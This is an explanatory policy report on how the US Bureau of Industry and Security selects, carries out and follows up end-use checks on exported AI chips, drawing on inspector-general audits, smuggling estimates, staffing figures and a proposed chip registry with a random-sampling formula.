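# End-use checks and post-shipment verification for AI chip exports

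## What end-use checks are and why AI chip controls depend on them

An end-use check is a visit by a US official to a foreign company that has bought, or wants to buy, goods under US export control. After a sale, the official goes to the address on the paperwork, looks for the goods and compares what is there with what the exporter declared. These checks are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods. Dual-use goods are commercial products that also have military uses, such as machine tools, some chemicals and advanced computer chips. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which of these goods need a license, and for which destinations, users and uses.

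There are two kinds of end-use check. A pre-license check takes place before the goods ship, when only the buyer can be examined, to establish that the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, to confirm that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as declared. BIS officers posted abroad, called export control officers, carry out most checks of both kinds. BIS analysts, called export compliance specialists, select the shipments, record the results and start the follow-up.

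Every check ends in a rating of "favorable" if the party seemed to be in compliance, "unfavorable" if there were signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check. BIS also keeps several lists of parties it has concerns about. Parties on the Watch List, which is internal, get extra screening when they next appear in a license application. The Unverified List is public and names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. The Entity List, also public, names foreign parties to whom exports require a license, which BIS often refuses.

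BIS can check exports whether or not they needed a license. This matters for AI chips because smugglers have done much of their buying in countries where, until November 2026, ordinary customers could receive the chips without a license. BIS is looking for diversion, which means sending goods to a user, use or country other than the one declared or authorized.

### One server, five owners

AI chips are the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, rarely sells to the final owner without intermediaries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual sales channels, and a single server with eight Nvidia chips can pass through all of them. Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The builder sells the finished server to a distributor.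 There are only a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors seldom sell to end customers, so the server goes to one of many small resellers around the world, which sells it to the company that runs the data center.

At each step, the seller knows its own customer and perhaps little else. Large orders are an exception, since they often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server builder and Nvidia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But chips from a modest order through a distributor can end up with an owner whose name only a small foreign reseller knows.

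The law gives companies at the top of the supply chain limited reason to look further down it. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. "Knowledge" is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech and includes "an awareness of a high probability", as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS also expects exporters to watch for red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a machine configuration unsuited to its stated destination. An exporter that sees a red flag must inquire, and it may not "self-blind", for example by instructing its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

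The exporter's liability may be a weak deterrent. Criminal penalties require a willful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without evidence that the exporter knew of the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist argue that exporters therefore have an incentive to do the minimum and to know as little as possible about who ends up with the chips. The foreign reseller is also liable, since EAR obligations follow the goods, but enforcing that liability is harder. A criminal case requires an indictment and usually extradition, and BIS may not be able to trace a chip through a foreign company's books without the local government's help.

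BIS holds license applications and export filings, which list quantities and end users. These records show how much has shipped to a customer over time, but not what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general recordkeeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. Data centers with "validated end user" status, a form of advance approval from BIS, are an exception and must keep such logs and report twice a year. Several researchers have proposed a chip registry that would record each exported chip's serial number, owner and location. Without one, BIS has no routine way to learn where a particular chip is once the first foreign buyer has it, and sending someone to look is one of the few ways to find out.

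### How many chips go missing

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would account for 1 to 40 percent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent. They extrapolated the chip count from press reports and online listings, using a simulation that draws repeatedly from ranges of plausible values for two smuggling routes.

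Grunewald and Fist model two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. The model multiplies the number of vendors selling banned chips in China (38 to 150) by the average number of chips each sells in a month (17 to 1,000). In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or the server builders. Grunewald and Fist assume one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They give a 75 percent chance that only the shell-company route was in serious use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

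The estimate is weakest on sales per vendor. The geometric midpoints of the ranges for the shell-company route are about 75 vendors selling about 130 chips each a month, or roughly 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. Yet the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which they treat as the bottom of their range. At that rate, the same 75 vendors would have sold about 15,000 chips a year. Assuming a higher figure is reasonable, because reporters documented single deals of 2,000 chips or more and may have missed the most professional smugglers, but the median depends heavily on that judgment. Grunewald and Fist also concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties.

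Their figure is also far above that of Grunewald and Aird (2023), who guessed in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the number for 2023 would be in the hundreds, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. In another paper that October, Fist and Grunewald gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Smuggling probably did increase. The United States banned two more Nvidia chips from China in October 2023, which raised the reward for smuggling, and the deals described in press reports grew from tens of chips to thousands. But part of the difference must come from the reporting itself, most of which did not exist when Grunewald and Aird made their guess, and we can't tell how large that part is from the two figures alone.

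Evidence that depends less on modeling also supports at least the claim that large-scale smuggling happens. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned Nvidia products on three Chinese online marketplaces, though they suspect some were fake. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting where servers worth $390 million were going.

### Which exports need a license in late 2026

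Exports of advanced AI chips to China have required a license since October 2022. Since November 2023, a license has also been required for deliveries anywhere in the world if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China (the EAR call these countries Country Group D:5). Some exporters began to doubt this after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to the law firms Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

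Since January 15, 2026, BIS has decided case by case on license applications to export some chips to China and Macau, which in practice it did not grant before. The policy covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance (TPP, the EAR's measure of computing speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis lists the conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. The Chinese customer must vet its users, including remote ones, and the application must describe the physical security at the receiving site. The policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to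 sell them to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore.

The larger change for inspectors came on November 19 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim rule requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter, or whoever transfers the chips later, meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

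Its other main provision requires an exporter to get a license, whatever the destination, if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million TPP in aggregate, according to Morrison Foerster's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 570 chips at the January policy's speed limit would reach it. A data center that takes on such customers after delivery needs a license at that point, and one that already had them has 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

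This reverses much of BIS's earlier position. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's current claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements are contestable.

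The license requirement probably helps end-use checks most by letting BIS check a buyer before the chips ship. Before November, a sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally produced no license application, so BIS could check only after the chips had arrived. Now BIS learns the buyer's name and address while it can still refuse the license, although the requirement doesn't by itself mean that an officer will visit. For exempt sales to US-owned companies, the exporter files a report instead. Much of the other new work falls on companies, because BIS requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership from Macau or D:5 countries.

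### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into three questions: where the chip is, who has it, and what it is used for. All three matter under the current rules, but a physical visit is better for answering some than others.

End-use checks are best at establishing where chips are. An officer in the server room can count machines and read serial numbers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for this purpose, though that is a judgment they did not test. The officer needs to know which chips should be there, or at least roughly how many. Equipment can also be faked, as US prosecutors allege in a 2026 case involving Super Micro servers. And a check confirms the chips' location only on the day of the visit. In one case that the news site The Information reported and Grunewald and Fist retell, a company in eastern China ordered about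 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips left for China some weeks later, and anyone who visited in the meantime would have found them where they were supposed to be.

A visit can only partly establish who the user is. Inspectors will discover if a company is only a mailbox, but they are much less likely to discover that a Singaporean firm with real offices and staff has a Chinese parent. Under the license rules, the legality of the sale often depends on who the parent is. Evidence of ownership is in corporate filings and shareholder registers, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or outside auditors search those before the sale, though they expect a sophisticated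 buyer to get past some of the searches.

Inspectors learn least from a site visit about how chips are being used. A rack of chips training a model for a hospital looks the same as one training a model for an army, and nothing on the floor of a data center in Malaysia shows that a customer is renting its chips from Shanghai. An inspector would need the operator's allocation logs and billing records to calculate how much computing each customer received, which is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed in use, the running time, and the number of chips. If the inspector also knew who owned the customers, this calculation would help considerably to determine whether a data center has crossed the November threshold. It would not show what the customers were computing, and Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not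 need an exceptional amount of computing.

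## Carrying out a check, from choosing the shipment to acting on the result

An end-use check has five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Export compliance specialists handle targeting, documentation and reporting. Export control officers carry out the inspection, and both groups share the scheduling.

Most public evidence on how BIS carries out these steps comes from two audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), published in May, covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS refuses licenses to send high-risk goods to Russia or Belarus, so its specialists looked for shipments to other countries that the buyer might send on to either one. AI chips reach China in much the same way. The auditors interviewed the eight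 specialists responsible and reviewed 157 of the checks: all 38 that BIS rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 of the 544 rated favorable. They chose mainly problem cases, so percentages from those 157 files do not apply to checks in general.

The same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, covers 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The auditors asked whether officers had made the visits, whether BIS had closed the files on time, and whether it had acted on bad results. Neither audit separates AI chips from other controlled goods. Chips go through the same procedure and software, but BIS may make more or fewer mistakes with them than with other goods.

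### Targeting

BIS issues a targeting strategy every year. Specialists are supposed to use it to pick out risky shipments or buyers from shipping records, license records and intelligence reports, then submit their selections to a supervisor for approval. Other BIS offices also send the specialists names of companies that have come up in intelligence.

According to the May audit, specialists search millions of shipping records a year by hand and track candidates in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the job to finding a needle in a haystack. The specialists' software was built for investigations and cannot combine data from several sources or suggest shipments to check, and the systems they search do not alert them to red flags. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export databases and work from extracts that colleagues pull for them.

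Each specialist also searched differently. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back as far as five years, and none carried out a risk assessment for their region. One had never heard of the targeting strategy. The auditors conclude that most specialists did not know or use it. This goes somewhat beyond their interview evidence, because they also write that most specialists didn't mention whether they used it. Specialists learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

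The look-back period matters for chips. The shell company in Malaysia described earlier moved its 2,400 chips out within weeks. An officer who visited five years later would find the chips missing, but probably couldn't find anyone who could explain where they went.

BIS answered that nearly 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks came back unfavorable or unverified, which it takes as proof that the checks work. The figure is right (132 of 676), but 94 of those 132 were checks the officer could not complete. The figure also doesn't show that the specialists chose well, because nobody knows what share of randomly chosen shipments would have failed. The specialists kept no record of why they picked a shipment, so BIS can't compare their past search methods.

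### Scheduling and the host government's consent

Once a supervisor has approved the check, the specialist notifies the foreign company, its government or both. The officer then agrees on a date with the US embassy and the local authorities. A US official has no power to enter a building in another country, so the visit depends on the company's consent and often on the government's. In China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes how governments can stop a check without openly refusing it, by leaving requests unanswered or putting off setting a date.

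BIS published that rule on October 7, 2022, to put pressure on such governments. It allows BIS to put a company on the Entity List if its government persistently prevents a check, even if the company has done nothing wrong. A policy memo issued the same day added two deadlines. According to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, BIS puts a party on the Unverified List if it has not been able to complete a check within 60 days of requesting it. If the government is to blame and another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the party to the Entity List.

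The threat seems to have worked, at least at first. Two months later the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, spoke of a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). A law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, records that BIS took 27 parties off the Unverified List after confirming they were legitimate. The number of verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, according to the June audit. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that time, so the policy probably wasn't the only cause.

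It is unclear whether BIS still applies the two deadlines, but there is no sign that it has withdrawn the policy. BIS's undated web page *Enforcement Policy Memos* lists the memo, and FinIntegrity, a website on financial crime, describes the policy as in force in an account that mentions events of October 2024. BIS may never have applied the first deadline strictly, however. Of the 65 Russia and Belarus checks that ended as unverified in fiscal 2023, almost all of which fell after the memo, only 8 led to a place on the Unverified List, though some of those failures may have had nothing to do with a government. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes the 60-day mark as the point where BIS starts the listing process, which leaves room for BIS to decide against listing.

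The United States can also press governments through the November 2026 rule, in which BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS does not define blocking checks as tolerating evasion, but a government that kept officers out of its data centers would risk these penalties.

Asking for consent tells the company when the officer is coming. A dishonest buyer can use the time to bring chips back from elsewhere, borrow some or prepare documents. US prosecutors allege that people acting for one buyer tampered with equipment on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Under the 2022 policy, a company could take almost two months to agree to a visit without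 missing the first deadline. BIS could request visits at shorter notice where the host government allows it, but officers would then probably find more often that nobody is there to open the server room.

### Inspection and documentation

Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for papers that the officer can compare with what is on site. The May audit lists the usual ones: the export license with its conditions, the export declaration, shipping documents such as the air waybill or invoice, and a description of the product, with pictures if possible. None of these is mandatory. Serial numbers are not on the list, although an invoice may include them. Without serial numbers, an officer can check that there are 40 servers, as the invoice says, but not that they are the same 40 the exporter shipped.

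In countries that no export control officer covers, special agents based in the United States make the visit. The officer or agent looks for the goods, collects evidence such as photographs, and writes a trip report that recommends a rating. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case management system, and a supervisor decides on the final rating. BIS guidance gives the specialist ten days after receiving the officer's results to submit a favorable check for closure, and five days for any other check.

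In 111 of the 157 files the auditors reviewed for the May audit, the system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. When asked, the specialists could produce more documents for 79 of the 111, since some of them kept emails, invoices and contracts elsewhere. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Missing evidence matters because supervisors rely on what is in the system, and a supervisor who sees only the officer's summary can't really test the recommended rating before approving it. For a chip shipment, photographs of the serial numbers may be the only evidence a second person could check.

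The June audit found that 99 of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong were still open, and that in 23 of those cases no officer had ever made the visit. The auditors blame poor oversight at BIS rather than Chinese obstruction. They recommend, among other things, that supervisors make sure specialists notify the officers, which suggests that some officers were never told about the visits they were supposed to make. The auditors redacted what the goods were at BIS's request, but the 23 shipments were worth only about $1.75 million in total. That would buy about 35 chips at the price in the Malaysian case, so the shipments can't have included any large order of AI chips.

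The other 76 verifications had missed the deadlines for closure. Half had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. BIS's management learned of all 99 only from the auditors. The software sends no reminders, so supervisors have to open the records one at a time to find overdue checks. BIS told the auditors that it would not add reminders because it plans to replace the system.

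### Reporting: what each rating triggers

A favorable rating ends the matter. After an unfavorable one, the specialist must put the parties on the Watch List and open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether there is a case to pursue. After an unverified rating, the specialist also puts the parties on the Watch List and may nominate them for the Unverified List.

The distinction between an unfavorable and an unverified check is awkward for chips. An officer needs signs of a violation to recommend "unfavorable". If the buyer can't produce the goods and the officer can't determine what happened to them, the check meets the definition of "unverified". So a company whose records show that it resold its chips to China faces an investigation, while one that has lost both its chips and its records may not, unless a specialist opens a lead anyway.

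Specialists often did not follow up on checks. In the May audit, 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks had no lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a Watch List entry, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. BIS says an entry should take days, but only 26 were on time by the auditors' count, and 23 took more than a year, the slowest 706 days. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the Russia sanctions. In the June audit, specialists had not opened a lead for five of the late checks, and for 13 they had not put the parties on the Watch List; the two groups may overlap. After the audit, BIS put the parties to those 13 checks on the Watch List, opened leads, or did both.

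The Watch List flags license applications, so it does little to stop a buyer who doesn't need a license. Most chip buyers in Malaysia and Singapore didn't need one until the November 2026 rule. Now that they do, BIS can approve a second order from a company that failed its first check if the company is added to the list too late.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2022 rule, exporters can't use license exceptions, which allow some controlled goods to ship without an individual license, for a party on the Unverified List. If the goods need no license, the exporter must first get a written statement from the buyer and must file an export declaration for every physical shipment. Listed companies can still buy American goods, and according to FinIntegrity the list is not meant as a punishment. A company gets off the list by showing BIS that it is legitimate, usually through a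 completed check. The Entity List is harder to leave because a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

Few unverified checks lead to a public listing. None of the 29 Russia and Belarus checks that ended as unverified in fiscal 2022 did. Specialists told the auditors that in 19 cases over the two years they should have made a nomination but hadn't. In one of these cases, the company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended listing the company, but the specialists did not nominate it.

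A lead still has to be investigated. According to the auditors, a case usually takes four to five years to investigate and close, and BIS had closed seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the audit period. Senior officials can also intervene. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) summarizes press reports about an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. In 2025, an official whom the Commerce Department has not identified told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Nvidia's top lawyer had called Kessler some weeks earlier. BIS says that it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". The Justice Department has since taken over the inquiry, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faces no charges. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick,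 deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported a source's allegation that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. These allegations concern investigations rather than end-use checks, but the same investigators follow up the leads that checks produce.

### BIS's reply

BIS accepted both recommendations in the June audit, which were to supervise checks from approval to closure and to report on them to the head of enforcement. It objected to the finding that it "has not taken adequate action" on China, saying the auditors had looked at only one part of its enforcement work. The auditors agreed that checks are one part, but pointed out that they are BIS's main means of confirming that buyers have not diverted goods. BIS also blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration, but the verifications in question go back to October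 2019, in President Trump's first term.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit, including written procedures, training and a central file for evidence. It rejected a study of what automated targeting would cost because it was already working on such tools, "pending available funding", and the auditors accepted this as sufficient. It also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check.

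The action plans for the two audits were due in early July and late August 2026, and neither appears to be public. There is some reason to wait for the details before considering the problem solved, because the same office criticized inconsistent targeting in 2020 and BIS agreed to write procedures then too. The auditors later found that the new guides explained how to enter data but gave little help with choosing a shipment.

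### An illustration: 40 servers for Johor

In this invented case, a US distributor gets a license to sell 40 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips, to Rimba Compute, a hosting company in the Malaysian state of Johor. The servers ship in March.

In August a specialist reviewing the past year's exports to Malaysia notices that Rimba was only four months old when it placed the order (targeting). Her supervisor approves a post-shipment verification. The specialist gets the license, the invoice and a list of serial numbers from the distributor and notifies Rimba and the Malaysian authorities. The officer responsible for Malaysia agrees with them on a date three weeks away (scheduling).

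At the data center the officer finds 28 servers, and their serial numbers match the list. The manager says the other 12 are at a second site, but can't give an address or show a transfer record. The officer photographs the labels and the empty racks (inspection). He has no proof that the missing servers, which hold 96 chips, have left Malaysia, so he recommends a rating of "unverified". The specialist files the officer's report with the photographs and the distributor's papers within five days, and her supervisor approves the rating (documentation).

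The specialist then puts Rimba on the Watch List and nominates it for the Unverified List (reporting). She could also open an investigative lead, but the rating doesn't require it. In October Rimba applies for a license to buy 60 more servers. The Watch List entry alerts the licensing officer to the failed check, and the officer asks where the 12 servers are before deciding. If the entry had taken 706 days, it would have been made more than a year and a half after the application, too late to flag it.

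## How many checks are made and how many would be enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. The total has grown from 1,033 in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. Those earlier figures come from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

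These figures cover all controlled goods. BIS doesn't break the total down by product, and there seems to be no public count of AI chip checks. The number may well be small, because the same officers also check the other goods BIS controls. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the great majority of checks in 2023 targeted Russian and Iranian evasion or diversion to China.

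### Officers, posts and money

Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks. In its reply to the May audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS said it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024) lists the officers' posts as of June 2024: Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. The analyst was in Canada. A year later the total was still 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each officer therefore made around 140 checks a year, or almost three a week.

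Singapore was the only post for export control officers in Southeast Asia. Officers also cover the countries around their post, so whoever worked there probably covered Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia too. Those four countries are among the five where BIS now requires a license for chips because of the diversion risk.

BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents from the United States to countries outside any officer's area, and the team usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six checks a day, the agents have enough time to find out whether a company exists but hardly enough to compare the serial numbers in a large data center. The Sentinel trips have no budget line of their own, and the Senate subcommittee found that BIS could check each of these countries only once every two to three years.

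BIS has since added posts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). These are probably export control officers, since the budget request includes 40 more of them, the same increase, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Kessler didn't say how many of the 25 posts were filled, or whether any of the new ones were in Southeast Asia.

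| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 11 or 12 | 25 | 65 |

The fiscal 2025 enforcement figure comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* by BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), and the fiscal 2026 total comes from the House Appropriations Committee. BIS had asked for a little over $300 million that year, so 65 officials is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. In June 2026 a member of the House proposed legally requiring at least 30 officers and coverage of every region of the world (Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*).

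At the recent pace per officer, 65 officers could make about 9,000 checks a year. But a specialist has to select and document each check, and the specialists fell behind when there were only 11 or 12 officers. Kessler also says enforcement staff already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

It is hard to tell how many people BIS has lost. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, and she asked BIS for its own figure. The number of enforcement positions has risen, but funded positions are not always filled. GAO found that 9 percent of BIS's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

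### How much of the trade the checks cover

The June audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compares the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong with the 9,349,553 exports there over the same five years. That is one verification for about every 14,600 exports. The rate ranged from one in about 32,600 in fiscal 2022 to one in about 8,000 in fiscal 2023.

BIS objected to this kind of comparison when the May audit made it for exports worldwide, because most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, don't call for a national security check. Total exports are indeed a poor denominator, but neither BIS nor the auditors have published a better one. If only one in a hundred of those exports to China and Hong Kong had been worth checking, BIS would have verified about one in 146 of the ones worth checking.

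BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025 and made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 of them. The November 2026 rule makes such checks possible for many more chip sales, but BIS has recently made very few.

The last of the May audit's six recommendations was for BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying the number depends on the administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an "arbitrary number" would push staff to rush. The Inspector General answered that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and that a shortage of staff is a reason to do the analysis.

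The auditors have the stronger argument. A number based on analysis isn't arbitrary, and BIS needs one to justify its budget. GAO found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not document how it chose the number of positions it requests each year. Without an estimate of how many checks are needed, it's hard to say whether 65 officers would be too few or too many.

The results of past checks don't show how often exports are diverted. Kurland told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about 25 percent of all checks come back unfavorable or unverified. The rate for the Russia and Belarus checks was slightly lower, at 19.5 percent (only 5.6 percent were unfavorable), which counts against BIS's claim that those checks prove its methods work. Because specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, the true rate of diversion could be much lower than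 either percentage, or higher if they choose the wrong shipments.

The subcommittee found that BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and none in Georgia, though public reporting had linked companies in both countries to Russian procurement. Exports to Armenia from four large US chipmakers were almost 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. The subcommittee blames a lack of money for the small number of checks.

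### A registry and a random sample

Random selection would avoid this problem. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald describe how to do it for AI chips. BIS would first set up a chip registry. Exporters would report each controlled chip they sell abroad, and owners would report when they resell, lose or destroy one. BIS could make this reporting a condition of a license that it would normally grant, much as it already requires reports on some high-performance computers.

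Every two weeks, BIS would draw chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to present them for inspection at short notice, for example by mailing them to a US office. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate, visit the owner's premises or temporarily bar it from buying more.

The sample has to be big enough that large-scale smuggling would very probably show up in it, but it doesn't have to include every smuggled chip. Fist and Grunewald set the threshold for large-scale smuggling at 10,000 missing chips, about the number in a large AI training cluster when they wrote.

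Suppose the registry holds S chips, of which smugglers have taken N. A chip drawn at random has a probability of N/S of being a smuggled one, and a probability of 1 − N/S of being where it should be. The probability that n draws all miss the smuggled chips is (1 − N/S)^n. If BIS wants a probability p of hitting at least one, it needs the probability of missing them all to be 1 − p:

(1 − N/S)^n = 1 − p

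Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the formula in the paper:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

With S = 1 million chips, N = 10,000 and p = 0.9, the required sample is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229 chips. To repeat the test every six months, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year. With 10 million chips and the same N, it would need about 4,600 a year. CNAS rounds these figures up to 500 and 5,000, or one chip in 2,000.

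The "90 percent confidence" in this calculation means that if 10,000 chips were missing, the half-yearly sample would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Finding a single missing chip doesn't show that smuggling is large-scale, because even if only 1,000 chips out of a million were missing, a year of inspections would have about a 37 percent chance of finding at least one. To tell the two cases apart, BIS would have to look at how many inspections failed.

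The 1 million figure was an estimate of the stock of exported chips in 2023 and is certainly too low now. CNAS designed the full program for up to 70 million chips, which it expected to be enough until the end of the decade. If the stock is growing at a steady rate from 1 million in late 2023 to 70 million at the end of 2030, it should now be about 6 million. This is an interpolation, and the real number could easily be half or double that. A stock of 6 million chips would mean about 1,380 inspections per half-year, or 2,760 a year, and each further million chips would add 460 a year.

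Grunewald and Fist later gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. If that many were missing from a registry of 6 million, fewer than 100 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A full year's sample of 2,760 would find about 64, enough to estimate the total within a much narrower range than theirs.

### What the formula takes for granted

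All this depends on a complete registry, since BIS can't select an unregistered chip for inspection. Reporting by the original exporter matters most. If a reseller in Malaysia passes on a registered chip without telling anyone, the registry still lists the reseller, who will have to explain where the chip went. But if half of the 10,000 smuggled chips were never registered, BIS could select only the other 5,000 and would need twice as many inspections.

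CNAS would exempt small purchases, such as eight chips (one server) or fewer, from the registry as long as they remain a small part of the market. This would weaken the registry's coverage somewhat. Shell companies that buy in small lots are one of the two main smuggling routes in Grunewald and Fist's own model, and the exemption would give them a reason to buy in even smaller lots.

A chip may also be missing because it failed and was scrapped. CNAS estimates that around 5 percent of data center chips fail each year, which it cites as evidence that data centers routinely replace chips. In a stock of 1 million, that is 50,000 failures a year, five times the number of smuggled chips BIS would be trying to detect. A smuggler could claim that missing chips had failed, so BIS would probably have to ask for proof of destruction.

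The formula also assumes that an inspection never mistakes a fake for a real chip. If an inspection exposes a smuggled chip only with probability d, then N/S becomes dN/S:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − dN/S)

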